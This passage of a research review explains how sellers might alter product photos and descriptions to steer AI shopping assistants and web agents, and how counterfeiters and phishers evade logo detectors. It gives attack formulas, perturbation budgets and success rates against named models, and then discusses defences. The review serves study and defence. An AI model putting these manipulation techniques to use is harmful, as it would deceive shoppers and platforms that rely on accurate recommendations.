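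The model's answer is text, so the attack raises the probability that it begins with "1." and the name of the seller's product. For the photo, Du and colleagues used the same repeated small steps as other pixel attacks. In place of a fixed budget they added two penalties:

*L* = *L*_target + *λ*_s · *L*_smooth + *λ*_m · *L*_size

*L*_target measures how far the model is from putting the product first. *L*_smooth penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and *L*_size penalises the total change, especially on the product. The two *λ* values set how much each penalty counts. For the text, software added a fluent passage to the description and avoided giveaway words such as "top" or "recommend". The combined attack alternated between altering the photo and the text, so that each could adapt to the other.

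Each product in a list took a turn as the attacker's product. If an attack always put that product first, the average gain would be 4.5 places, because gains would range from zero for the product already in first place to nine for the one in last. The table compares the results with that maximum.

| What the seller changed | Average gain in places | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo and text, by an ordinary AI tool | 0.30 | 7% |
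| Text, by computed attack | 0.73 | 16% |
| Photo, by computed attack | 1.30 | 29% |
| Photo and text, by computed attack | 2.25 | 50% |

In the first row, two commercial OpenAI models improved the listing as an honest seller might, without any information about the ranking. Their edits to a basketball's photo and text left it in third place, while the computed attack moved it to first.

Du and colleagues conclude that the photo and the text reinforce each other, because their combined effect of 2.25 places is larger than the sum of their separate effects, 1.30 for the photo and 0.73 for the text. But the difference is only 0.22 places, measured on a single model, and they report no margin of error. The more useful finding here is that the photo had a larger effect than the text, even though the brand and price were written beside it.

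Large gains in rank often came with visible damage to the photo. Removing the penalty on the total amount of change raised the average gain from 2.25 to 2.72 places, but visibly distorted the photos. Doubling the attack's two penalties cut the average gain to 1.53 places. Some products rose easily with hardly any visible change, but one went from tenth place to first only with obvious blemishes, which Du and colleagues count as a failure.

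These results are only weak evidence of how an outsider would fare against a real marketplace. The attacker had full access to the model that did the ranking, and Du and colleagues did not check whether the altered listings also worked on another model. The attacker's product was also already among the ten. The seller of the white trainers would first have to get them onto such a list, and a false brand label might help with that step.

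Even a successful attack may do little for a seller's sales on an ordinary results page. Yu estimates that moving up one place on Amazon increases sales by 0.36% to 1.7%, so a gain of 1.3 places would add only about 0.5% to 2%.

### Assistants that pick one product

An AI shopping assistant may name only one product, so ranking second can be worth nothing. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this with the method they had used on photographs of public figures. They used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

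Researchers showed six AI models pictures of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. All six recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the photo of the cheap watch so that its embedding moved towards that of a Rolex Submariner, which costs about $10,000, and all six models switched to the cheap watch.

In another example, very close to the case of the white trainers, they altered a photo of worn-out, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, with a budget of 16/255. The change made Grok connect the shoes with Air Jordans, so it praised their "Air Jordan styling" and recommended them over a brand-new pair.

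The attack can also turn models against a product they prefer. All six models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch. Zhang and colleagues then altered the Apple photo to resemble a toy watch made of candy, with a budget of only 4/255. They write in the body of the paper that most of the models then preferred the Samsung, but in a caption that all of them did. At the same budget, their attempts to make models see one particular celebrity as another almost always failed. Sabotage may need a smaller alteration because the product only has to look worse than its rival. A seller can't normally edit a rival's photo, but an affiliate who publishes product comparisons could do it more easily because they choose all the pictures.

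The last test involved ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's photo with one of a candy watch, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. When asked to choose a luxury watch from the first three results, the assistant picked the candy watch because it looked "more premium". The researchers changed only the photo, so the title beside it presumably still described a real smartwatch and made the false image more convincing.

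Each of these product tests is a single example, and Zhang and colleagues selected the pictures by hand. The success rates in their paper come from larger tests on faces and on filters for explicit images, so it is unknown how often the attack would work on a random pair of products. In the watch and shoe comparisons, the models saw only pictures, without the prices, reviews and specifications that a shop would show.

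### What can give the attack away

An assistant that explains its choice may name the wrong brand. A shopper who reads about "Air Jordan styling" beside a picture of tattered shoes has a reason to look again. Zhang and colleagues note that a narrow question, such as one that allows only a one-sentence reply, can keep the wrong brand name out of the answer. An attacker on social media may be able to ask such a question, but in a shop the customer chooses the question, so a dishonest seller can't rely on this. The error matters less if an assistant buys without showing its reasons.

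Visible text also makes the attack harder, as with the medicine boxes and news articles in the same study. Altering a whole screenshot of a news article, including the words, misled several models about who the article was about, but the attack failed when the question was about what the article said. A seller controls the pixels of the product photo but not those of the marketplace's page, where the title and price appear.

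The changes can also be visible. Zhang and colleagues showed three of the models an original picture and its altered version side by side, and the models identified them as pictures of two different people. But when the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, the models picked the right one and cited the noise in it. A shopping assistant would not normally get that question or have the original for comparison.

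### Prices and descriptions beside the picture

Agents that shop on web pages usually get text as well as pictures. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had to choose one of eight products that all matched the request, so a random choice would select the attacker's product 12.5% of the time. The attacker could edit only that product's photo and description, and could see the agent's choices but had no access to its model.

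Jiang and colleagues first changed only the photo, within 8/255, to move its embedding towards popular search terms, such as a material or a brand. They gave "Nike shoes" as an example. This is the closest published test to claiming a brand in front of a shopping agent, although it has no separate figures for brands. The share of tests in which the agent chose the product rose from 11.8% to 18.8% with GPT-4.1 as its model, and from 6.5% to 25.3% with Qwen-2.5-VL. If this experiment was about as large as the main one, which had 100 rounds per setting, chance could easily explain the rise with GPT-4.1, but not the one with Qwen.

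Rewording the product's description had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product after another AI model had repeatedly reworded the description, and how often it did so when the attacker had also changed the photo.

| Agent's model | New description | New description and altered photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61% | 62% |
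| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 21% |

The altered photo added between one and eight points. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that the photo mattered more than the text. Access to the ranking model probably explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues computed the photo on the same model that did the ranking, while Jiang and colleagues had to rely on transfer from 19 CLIP models. Rewording doesn't require such access, because the attacker can try a description and see what the agent does.

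Simple boasting did slightly better than careful rewording on GPT-4.1, with a 70% success rate, but it was easy to spot. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that someone had manipulated one of the eight products, it identified the boastful product 97% to 98% of the time. It identified a product with only an altered photo 20% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. An altered photo may appeal to a seller who expects the platform to check text for manipulation.

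A price should be harder to override than a general impression of quality. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, built 200 shopping screens modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each showed an expensive product and a cheap one, and the user set a clear price limit. The attacker sold the expensive product and wanted the agent to click on it anyway. The attack did the opposite of the Rolex trick, moving the photo's embedding towards the average of 500 cheap items so that the picture would no longer match the high price printed beside it.

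When the attacker had full access to the agent's model, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on one agent and 79% on another, compared with 4% for unaltered photos. A visible "Best Deal" label on the photo succeeded 32% of the time on the first agent. Photos altered using two open models also worked on GPT-4o 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%. Without the attack, each of these three models chose the expensive product only 2% of the time.

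Qian and Kang read the explanations that agents gave after successful attacks. In 45% of them, the agent mentioned the high price but still described the product as good value. In 30%, it ignored the price, in one case saying "This looks like the most basic model." In the other 25%, it attributed a neighbouring product's price to the attacker's product. The explanations don't prove what happened inside the model, but attention measurements on one model are consistent with them. The share of its attention on the price text fell from 28% to 11%, and the share on the image rose from 32% to 58%.

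The attacker had an unusual advantage in the test, knowing the screen layout and where the product would appear. A real seller uploads a photo without knowing which products will surround it or what size of screen will display it. The agent also made only one click, whereas a real purchase takes several steps, which gives the agent more chances to notice the price. When software checked the price separately before the click, the attack's success rate against the first agent fell from 82% to 12%.

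### Better photographs of the same product

A seller may not need computed pixel patterns. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) changed only a product's presentation, such as the lighting, background, framing and props. They used 100 product photos from Amazon, along with pictures of houses, hotels and job candidates, and had nine vision-language models choose between pairs of pictures.

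In their method, an image generator makes two edited versions of a photo, and a panel of AI judges picks the better one. The judges see each pair in both orders, and the software discards any vote that changes with the order. A language model then uses the judges' comments to write new editing instructions for the losing version, and the process repeats until the votes are about evenly split. The instructions require the product to stay recognisably the same, since the software could otherwise win votes by replacing it with a better one.

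To describe the choices, Cherep and colleagues use a standard model in which every picture has a hidden value *U*:

P(*a* chosen over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)))

Two pictures of equal value each win half the time. A lead of 1 in value gives a picture a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Each round of editing is meant to increase the picture's lead over the earlier version.

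The edits substantially changed which pictures the nine models chose. Asking the image generator to make the product more appealing had an effect on its own, and the contest increased it. The edited pictures also influenced 154 human participants. Making the pictures more alike before the choice, for example in their backgrounds, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

This seems to conflict with the result of Du and colleagues, where an ordinary AI makeover raised a product only 0.30 places. Besides pictures, their model had descriptions and prices for ten products, while Cherep and colleagues gave the models only two pictures and an instruction. A nicer background probably matters less when the model has more information. The two studies also used different models and image editors.

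Someone selling plain white trainers could use such edits openly, because the buyer receives the shoes in the picture. If the edits make assistants more likely to recommend the trainers, the seller gets much of the benefit of a false brand label without claiming a brand. The edits could be deceptive if they copied the look of a famous brand's photographs to suggest a connection to that brand, but Cherep and colleagues did not test that.

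### Newer models and real shoppers

Zhang and colleagues tested six models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the makers of those models have since released stronger ones. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of altered product photos on the newer models. The other attacks were tested on even older models. Zhang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because their technique is about ten years old and still works on current models. Recent models handle misleading words in pictures better than earlier ones did, which is a reason for some doubt, although a model can get better at reading without getting better at resisting pixel changes.

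Newer research on steering assistants has used text rather than images. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, added a true but meaningless sentence to product descriptions, saying the product did not contain "blizyester", a substance they had invented. Models trained to protect users then marked down products that lacked this assurance. The trick worked on some leading models across four sets of real listings and broke none of the platforms' listing rules. Sellers who can steer an assistant with one true sentence have less reason to spend time altering photographs.

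*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most studies of AI product recommendations send questions written by the researchers straight to the model, while shoppers use consumer apps. Zhang and colleagues' test with ChatGPT Atlas comes closer to everyday use, but the assistant still worked from a prepared screenshot. None of these studies measured whether an altered photo led a real customer to buy anything.

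## Hiding a brand from logo detection: what has been seen in practice

The tests on rankings and shopping assistants took place in laboratories. The best evidence of what sellers do in practice is about counterfeiters who hide a brand. Their methods depend on how marketplaces look for brands.

### How marketplaces screen photographs

*Image Matters* (Gandhi, Kokkula and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Walmart's research group built to find forbidden content in product photographs. It looked for nudity, weapons, competitors' logos, self-awarded "best seller" badges and false "Made in USA" marks. Counterfeits were not among its stated targets, but finding a small forbidden logo in a large photo is the same technical task.

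The team had very few examples to train on, so they made their own. They cropped logos tightly, scaled, rotated or distorted them at random, and pasted them onto ordinary product photos. They used about 100,000 acceptable photos to produce 100,000 training pictures for each type of forbidden logo. Because they knew where each logo was, they didn't have to mark its position by hand. They also pasted in similar-looking permitted logos to teach the model the difference.

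An early Walmart model classified the whole photograph. It detected a "Made in USA" logo on one product but missed a different version of the logo on another. To find out why, the team put the detected logo into another photo, and the model missed it there too. It had apparently learned to rely on the main product instead of the logo. For logos, Walmart switched to a detector that gave each logo it found a confidence score.

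The highest scores determined whether the system blocked a photo or sent it to a human reviewer. Someone can hide a brand from such a system by lowering the detector's confidence far enough, even if the logo is still recognisable.

Marketplaces reveal less about their current systems. ITIF's *USTR Should Count Search Indexing Evasion as Notorious Market Conduct* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, quotes two descriptions. AliExpress combines confirmed cases of image infringement with keywords and product codes. Temu states that its image recognition can detect "subtle or modified brand marks". Neither description includes an error rate, but Temu's suggests that sellers modify logos often enough for a marketplace to prepare for it. ITIF adds that both companies emphasise logos and other trademarks, so a stolen photograph with no visible trademark may get through.

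### Missing names and disguised logos

The simplest way to avoid a text filter is to leave the brand's name out of the listing's text, and ITIF reports that counterfeit sellers tend to do this. *US trade representative should shine a spotlight on Chinese counterfeits*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by someone who bought 51 products from Temu, AliExpress and SHEIN, describes a medicine that a Temu seller listed as "cold relief". The photos and packaging showed Theraflu, a Haleon brand, and Haleon told the buyer that the product was most probably counterfeit. Because the photos showed the brand in full, the seller hid it only from software that reads the listing's text.

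The buyer judged nearly half of the 51 products to be likely counterfeits. One person chose all the products, so the share doesn't show how common fakes are on these platforms.

There is less public evidence about sellers who disguise the logo itself. *Online Brand Protection* (2026), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, lists deliberate attempts to disguise a trade mark among the signs that a listing may offer fakes. The firm advises brand owners to search by image as well as by keyword, since sophisticated sellers do not always use the brand's name. The article is practitioners' advice and gives no figures for how many sellers blur, cover or remove logos.

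ITIF also describes a Temu seller who used an altered version of a product photo from SpiritHoods, a small American company. SpiritHoods sells a hooded faux-fur coat for $449, and the Temu seller offered a product for $91.61. ITIF does not explain what the seller changed or why. The seller might have been trying to defeat image matching, or might have just adapted a stolen picture for the listing.

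In this case the seller may not have needed to defeat image matching outside Temu. When ITIF searched Google with SpiritHoods' official photo, it found likely counterfeits on eBay and DHgate but nothing from Temu or AliExpress. ITIF thinks Temu and AliExpress probably limit what search engines can index, but acknowledges they may have ordinary reasons, such as saving server resources. Whatever the reason, a brand owner who relies on Google's image search will miss even unaltered copies of its photo on these platforms.

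### Hidden links

Some counterfeiters leave the brand out of their marketplace listings. *Hidden Links* (January 2026), a report from the United Nations' crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), examines listings that appear to offer a legitimate generic product, with no infringing image or keyword, but lead to the delivery of a counterfeit. Affiliates and influencers promote the links on social media, on outside websites or in closed online groups, where buyers learn what they will actually receive.

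ChannelX's *Amazon Hidden Links lawsuit against social influencers* (2020) covers an early court case against promoters who showed customers photos of a plain product and a luxury counterfeit side by side, with the text "Order this/Get this." In one post, they wrote the marketplace's name as "Ama*zon". The customers knew they were buying fakes, so the promoters had to deceive only the marketplace.

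Barnett (2025), who writes about brand protection, found a similar arrangement on Yupoo, a photo-hosting site. Sellers post pictures of fakes in albums there and link the albums to generic listings on marketplaces such as AliExpress and DHgate. Buyers learn from the album which of the listing's options stands for the fake. Barnett calls the practice "fairly prevalent" on Yupoo. He connects the growing use of such albums to marketplaces acting faster on complaints about fakes in their listings.

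The photo in a hidden-link listing accurately shows a generic product, so hidden links do not count as hiding a brand by altering an image. Even a perfect logo detector would find nothing wrong. The deception is about what the parcel will contain, and marketplaces usually learn that only when someone orders the product. Barnett (2022) notes that getting such a listing removed generally requires a test purchase. The alternative is to act against the site that sends the buyers. UNICRI proposes AI tools that would simulate test purchases and compare the advertised and delivered goods.

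This method suits a counterfeiter with a social media following, because every customer has to come from outside the marketplace. It is useless to Schneider and Apruzzese's fashion seller, who wants to find customers through the search engine. It is unclear how many hidden links exist, since listings that look innocent are hard to count.

According to UNICRI, counterfeiters use hidden links in response to better image recognition and keyword filters. If so, stricter screening led at least some of them to avoid showing the logo, which they can do without knowing how to compute adversarial perturbations.

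### Phishing pages as a parallel

Researchers have measured logo hiding much more thoroughly in phishing, where a criminal copies a company's website to steal passwords. If a page shows PayPal's logo at an address that isn't PayPal's, a logo-based detector flags it. If no known brand reaches a set similarity score, the detector treats the page as harmless. A marketplace that screens for protected logos has a similar problem, because it won't flag a logo it fails to recognise.

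Ji and colleagues tested seven detectors on real phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Their largest test set had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. Even on the 312,355 pages that imitated brands the detectors covered, six of the detectors missed 38.6% on average.

To see why, the researchers examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of the six detectors. The table gives the most common findings for three of the logo-based detectors.

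| What the missed page showed | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | Involution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logo that looked like the real one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 24.0% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| Changed background behind the logo | 2.6% | 15.7% | 0.7% |
| Logo combined with others | 6.3% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Text added to the image | 3.6% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No logo | 4.4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
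| Changed logo colour | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |

Ji and colleagues call these evasion strategies, but the pages alone don't show intent. A phisher with an old copy of a bank's website will use an outdated logo without thinking about the detector. When the researchers added more versions of each brand's logo to the reference list, Phishpedia's detection rate on known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%, so some of the apparent evasion was due to logos missing from that list.

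They also altered logos themselves, to compare visible changes with computed ones. Removing the logo cut Phishpedia's detection rate on pages with misspelled addresses from 68% to 11%, blurring it cut the rate to 32% and changing its font to 35%, but rotating it only to 66%. Five kinds of computed perturbation left the rate between 53% and 62%, so a phisher with an ordinary image editor could do better than one who computed pixel changes.

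Those modest effects contrast with an earlier and more alarming result. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a network to alter logos so that a recognition model would become unsure of the brand. For each protected brand *i*, the model gives a probability *pᵢ* that the logo belongs to it. The network learned to push these towards

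*p′ᵢ* = min(*pᵢ*, 0.5)

The attack aimed to keep every brand's probability at or below 50%. The detectors flagged a page only when a brand's probability exceeded a threshold set above 80%, so the altered logo would pass. The attack evaded detection up to 95% of the time, and it also worked on models that the researchers had not used to train the network.

The 95% is the attack's best result against the part of the detector that names the logo. Ji and colleagues later tried two versions of the same attack on complete detectors, and Phishpedia still flagged 53% of the pages with one version and 62% with the other. The tests used different models and data, so both results could be right, but the gap suggests that success against a logo recogniser can overstate success against a complete detector.

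### Whether people notice

A phishing page has to get past the detector and still convince the victim. Lee and colleagues asked about 250 people to compare logos the researchers had altered with the originals, and the participants did not spot significant differences. But a victim sees the whole page, and the logo is only one part of it.

People can also miss visible changes to a logo. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) gave text logos new fonts and used an image generator to redraw picture logos in the same style. The 150 participants in their user studies had a detection rate of 0.59 on the resulting pages, which the researchers describe as barely better than a coin toss.

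People may be poor at spotting ordinary phishing pages too, so altered pages should be compared with unaltered ones. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison with 470 participants. Half judged genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged genuine pages and phishing pages that had got past a detector. Each person saw 15 pages from 15 well-known brands.

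The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves by adding images at the foot of the page, introducing typing errors, making the password visible or using a new background picture. Three of these changes fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. The exception was typing errors, which were easier to notice, although a new background changes far more of the page. People who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

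Yuan and colleagues also showed participants real criminals' phishing pages that had bypassed a security company's detector, with changes such as blurry logos and background patterns. Participants spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages, which is less encouraging for someone hiding a brand on a marketplace. All the participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual.

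Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* by not mentioning phishing to their 126 participants. The pages came from a security company's detector, whose confidence had been too low for it to block them automatically. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but some of those in the study fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. Yuan and colleagues object that people who don't know a study's purpose may give unreliable answers, and that this study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison.

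A counterfeiter can make cruder changes than a phisher can, because buyers who want a fake may even take a blurred logo as a hint.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing detector that had given uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in one month. They attributed most of its failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, and found no sign that attackers had used gradients.

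In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. In academic papers, an attack is usually judged by how many queries it needs, but time also matters to a criminal. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning presented at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

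Ji and colleagues found a possible sign of computed changes. Among the pages that Phishpedia missed, 206 had a realistic logo that it had located correctly. For 190 of them, the similarity score lay between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83. The researchers suggest that attackers might be learning to keep logos convincing while staying under the threshold.

That evidence is weak. The pages were in the sample because Phishpedia had missed them, so their scores had to be low, and compression or a slightly different version of the logo could have the same effect. The picture-quality measures do not help much either. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

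PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / *e*)

where *e* is the typical difference between two pictures' pixel values, calculated as a root mean square. A perturbation budget of 8/255 would keep PSNR above 30. Ji and colleagues counted pictures with a PSNR above 4, which allows a typical difference of about 160 steps out of 255. Nearly all the logos passed, but so would many unrelated pictures. The researchers also had to choose the original logos for comparison themselves, because they did not know which ones the phishers had copied.

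A successful invisible change would leave little for anyone to notice, and Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic research on how to recognise one.

Evidence from other areas of security may not carry over to marketplaces. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives three reasons why gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions. Attackers can't see the model's gradients, outsiders can't easily query the system, and the features of network traffic are so closely linked that an attacker can't change them freely. Only the first applies fully to a seller, because pixels can be changed independently and a seller can see whether a listing stays online.

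### From hiding a brand to claiming one

The phishing studies measure the opposite of what the fashion seller wants. Lee and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that make an unknown logo look like a protected brand, because a phisher would gain nothing from them. Phishing detectors flag a page when they recognise a brand at the wrong address.

Claiming a brand is also harder than hiding one under the detector's own rules. One Facebook logo in Ji and colleagues' collection got past Phishpedia with a similarity score of 0.78, just under the 0.83 threshold. To claim a brand, an altered picture would have to reach that threshold for the chosen brand and score higher for it than for any other. Plain white trainers may not have anything that the detector would treat as a logo.

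These systems sometimes detect a famous brand where there is none, even without an attack. Phishpedia wrongly flagged 406 of 2,500 copies of legitimate web pages, or 16%. Ji and colleagues explain that most of the detectors misidentify unfamiliar brands as familiar ones. The 2,500 copies came from 100 websites, each saved once a month for 25 months, so repeated mistakes on a few sites could account for many of the 406 errors. Even so, a small maker's logo could be mistaken for a famous brand's, and a seller who noticed could take advantage of it.

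There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a seller who altered a photograph so that a search engine or marketplace filed the product under another brand. It may still have happened, since a platform that finds a wrong label can correct it without publishing anything. Cases may also have appeared in Chinese-language trade reports but not in English-language research.

False brand claims do happen by other means. *Fake signatures, fake lawyers* (Srivastav and Aryan, 2026) reports on an investigation by an Indian law firm, K Analysis, into counterfeiters who posed as the legal owners of brands such as Remy Marquis, a French perfume maker. They deceived several platforms, among them Amazon, Flipkart and Myntra, with forged trademark papers that carried genuine signatures copied from public filings. When the platforms wrote to check, accomplices answered. The platforms came to believe that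 the counterfeiters held the rights to the brand in India, and an altered photograph could not have convinced them of that.

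## Making brand recognition harder to fool

Some counterfeiters blur or cover a logo so that software misses it but buyers still recognise it. In 2021 Alibaba ran a public contest on this problem, the Robust Logo Detection challenge, in which teams had to find and name the logos in product photographs altered to defeat detectors.

### Training on altered photographs

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective and Robust Detector for Logo Detection*, describe a logo detector that came second in a competition among 36,489 teams. They write that dishonest merchants already use adversarial methods against logo detectors, but give no example. They trained their detector on 584,920 photographs from the Open Brands collection, with about 1.3 million marked logos. The test set had 50,472 photographs with visible interference, and the team did not know which operations had produced it.

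The entry's detector examined each picture at several sizes because the average logo took up less than 1% of the image. Resizing also helps break up a computed pixel pattern. The team added copies of the training pictures with noise, blur, and artificial rain and fog, and changed how the detector learned rare brands.

During training, each marked logo pushes the detector's score for that brand up and its scores for other brands down. A brand with few pictures gets pushed down far more often than up, so the detector learns hardly ever to name it. Jia and colleagues corrected this with two weights:

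weight on upward pushes = 1 + 4 · (1 − *f*(*g*)), weight on downward pushes = *f*(*g*)

with *f*(*g*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(*g* − 0.8))), where *g* is the brand's total upward push so far divided by its total downward push. For a well-represented brand with *g* = 1, the weights are about 1.3 and 0.9. For a rare brand with *g* = 0.2, they are about 5 and 0.0007, so the detector almost ignores the downward pushes.

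The finished detector scored 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding many logos with few false reports and marking their positions accurately. Jia and colleagues report that the rare-brand weights improved performance by about 16.1% and the multiple sizes by about 3.9%. Training on altered copies helped less than either. They give no score for unaltered versions of the test pictures, so it is unclear how much the alterations still lowered the detector's score.

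Most of the gain therefore came from recognising rare brands better, which a detector needs to do whether or not anyone tampers with photographs. It also suggests that counterfeiters might look for weaknesses among rare brands. The survey *Deep Learning for Logo Detection* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists Open Brands at 1.4 million pictures of 559 brands, or about 2,600 per brand. PL8K covers 7,888 brands, but with an average of only about 380 pictures each and as few as 20 for some. A marketplace that protects thousands of small brands will have a detector trained on very few pictures of some of them.

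Training on altered copies works best against alterations similar to those in the training set, and a deceiver can choose a different kind. *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images* deals with social media uploaders who add graphic patterns to forbidden pictures to get them past screening. The proposed defence locates the patterns, so it does not have to recognise the picture underneath.

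Blur, rain and fog also make a logo harder to detect, so training on images with these effects helps against sellers who hide a brand, but not against those who add a logo. *Bonik Somiti* (2026), a study of informal online markets in Bangladesh, surveyed buyers, 38 of whom reported that sellers had used edited images or overlays to hide defects or falsely display brand logos. That count covers both practices, so the number who saw false logos may be much smaller.

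### What platforms have reported since

*WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Tencent published in November, describes five vision-language models for tasks such as catalogue management and product search. Tencent runs the Chinese app WeChat and its online shops, and the models together handle on the order of billions of requests a day. The training data include the positions of brand logos, as well as pictures in which the requested item is absent, so that the models learn not to invent one.

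On ordinary listings, the largest model identified the product's brand correctly 83.1% of the time. It scored 58.9 out of 100 at finding logos, on a measure that penalises both missed logos and false reports. The best rival model, which was about five times larger, scored 59.3. The models therefore make many mistakes even without tampering. Xie and colleagues tested them on 28 sets of tasks but do not describe any as containing deliberately altered pictures, so the models' resistance to tampering remains unmeasured.

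*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real attempts by sellers to evade a platform's rules. The team, which included Alibaba staff and is not the one behind UnivIntruder, collected 13,961 shop images in which sellers had hidden or disguised forbidden advertising claims, for example about weight loss, by methods such as cropping and mosaics. The best vision-language model of the time chose at least one correct category of violation for 58.8% of the images, and human experts did so for 69.2%. The researchers had removed the images on which all their screening models agreed, so the scores understate performance on typical listings, and newer models probably do better. The images do not concern brands, but the experts' difficulty suggests that human review will not settle every doubtful case.

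### Adversarial training

Rain and fog are random, whereas an attacker computes the change that does the most damage. Adversarial training puts that computation into the training itself:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over all |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* for a training picture, *y* for its correct label and *ε* for the perturbation budget. The inner part finds the small change to the picture that most increases the model's error, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed picture. Each step of the inner attack needs its own gradient, so training with three steps takes roughly four times the computation of ordinary training.

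Xu and colleagues tested their attack, UnivIntruder, on 13 models hardened with some form of adversarial training. The models classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attack succeeds more than 95% of the time against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, but it succeeded between 14.7% and 30.4% of the time against the hardened ones, even though it could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the 8/255 limit used in their training.

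The defence was less effective at keeping the correct label than at blocking the attacker's. The hardened models classified only 56% to 64% of the altered pictures correctly, so many pictures that did not get the attacker's label still got a wrong one. If the results carried over to brands, attempts to pass a product off as a particular brand would fail at least two times in three, while attempts to hide a brand would succeed about four times in ten.

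The models with the best accuracy on ordinary pictures, about 95%, needed extra training data, typically millions of pictures. Models trained without it scored between 83.5% and 92.2%, compared with about 93% for ordinary classifiers. Xu and colleagues also warn that adversarial training could be too expensive for the largest vision-language models.

The loss of accuracy is larger in models that match pictures with words. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), an ordinary CLIP model correctly classified 59.7% of unaltered ImageNet photographs but only 1.2% of altered ones. One adversarially trained version, TeCoA, scored 34.9% and 18.9%, and another, FARE, 48.8% and 14.0%. A marketplace using either version would mislabel many more honest listings to stop a few dishonest ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that hardened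 CLIP models did worse than ordinary ones in most tests on pictures with difficult natural variation, and sellers' photographs vary a great deal.

For brands, the most worrying loss is the ability to read names on products and boxes. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put different image encoders into the same vision-language model and asked it questions about text in photographs. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

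| Image encoder | Correct answers, unaltered pictures | Correct answers, altered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.9% | 0% |
| CLIP with later adversarial training on ImageNet (FARE) | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training on web pictures and captions, then on ImageNet | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial training on web pictures and captions only | 42.3% | 17.8% |

The last encoder read almost as well as ordinary CLIP. Comparing it with the encoder above it suggests that the final round of training on ImageNet caused most of the loss in reading ability, perhaps because ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to teach a model to read. A marketplace that wants a hardened brand recogniser should therefore probably train it on captioned pictures with plenty of text. Even the best encoder answered fewer than half as many questions correctly on altered pictures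 as on the originals.

Hardening also has to start with the image encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept an ordinary CLIP encoder and applied adversarial training only to the rest of a vision-language model, the model's average accuracy on questions about unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy on altered images remained zero.

Attackers trying to make the model produce a chosen caption succeeded nearly every time against ordinary CLIP. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255 and little at 8/255, while the encoders trained on altered web pictures blocked most attempts. This test is the closest to faking a product's brand, but it used only 25 photographs with three target captions each.

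Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes does not prepare a model for larger changes, another brand's logo or printed words. A seller facing a model trained this way could switch to any of these, although buyers are more likely to notice larger changes.

### Cleaning the picture first

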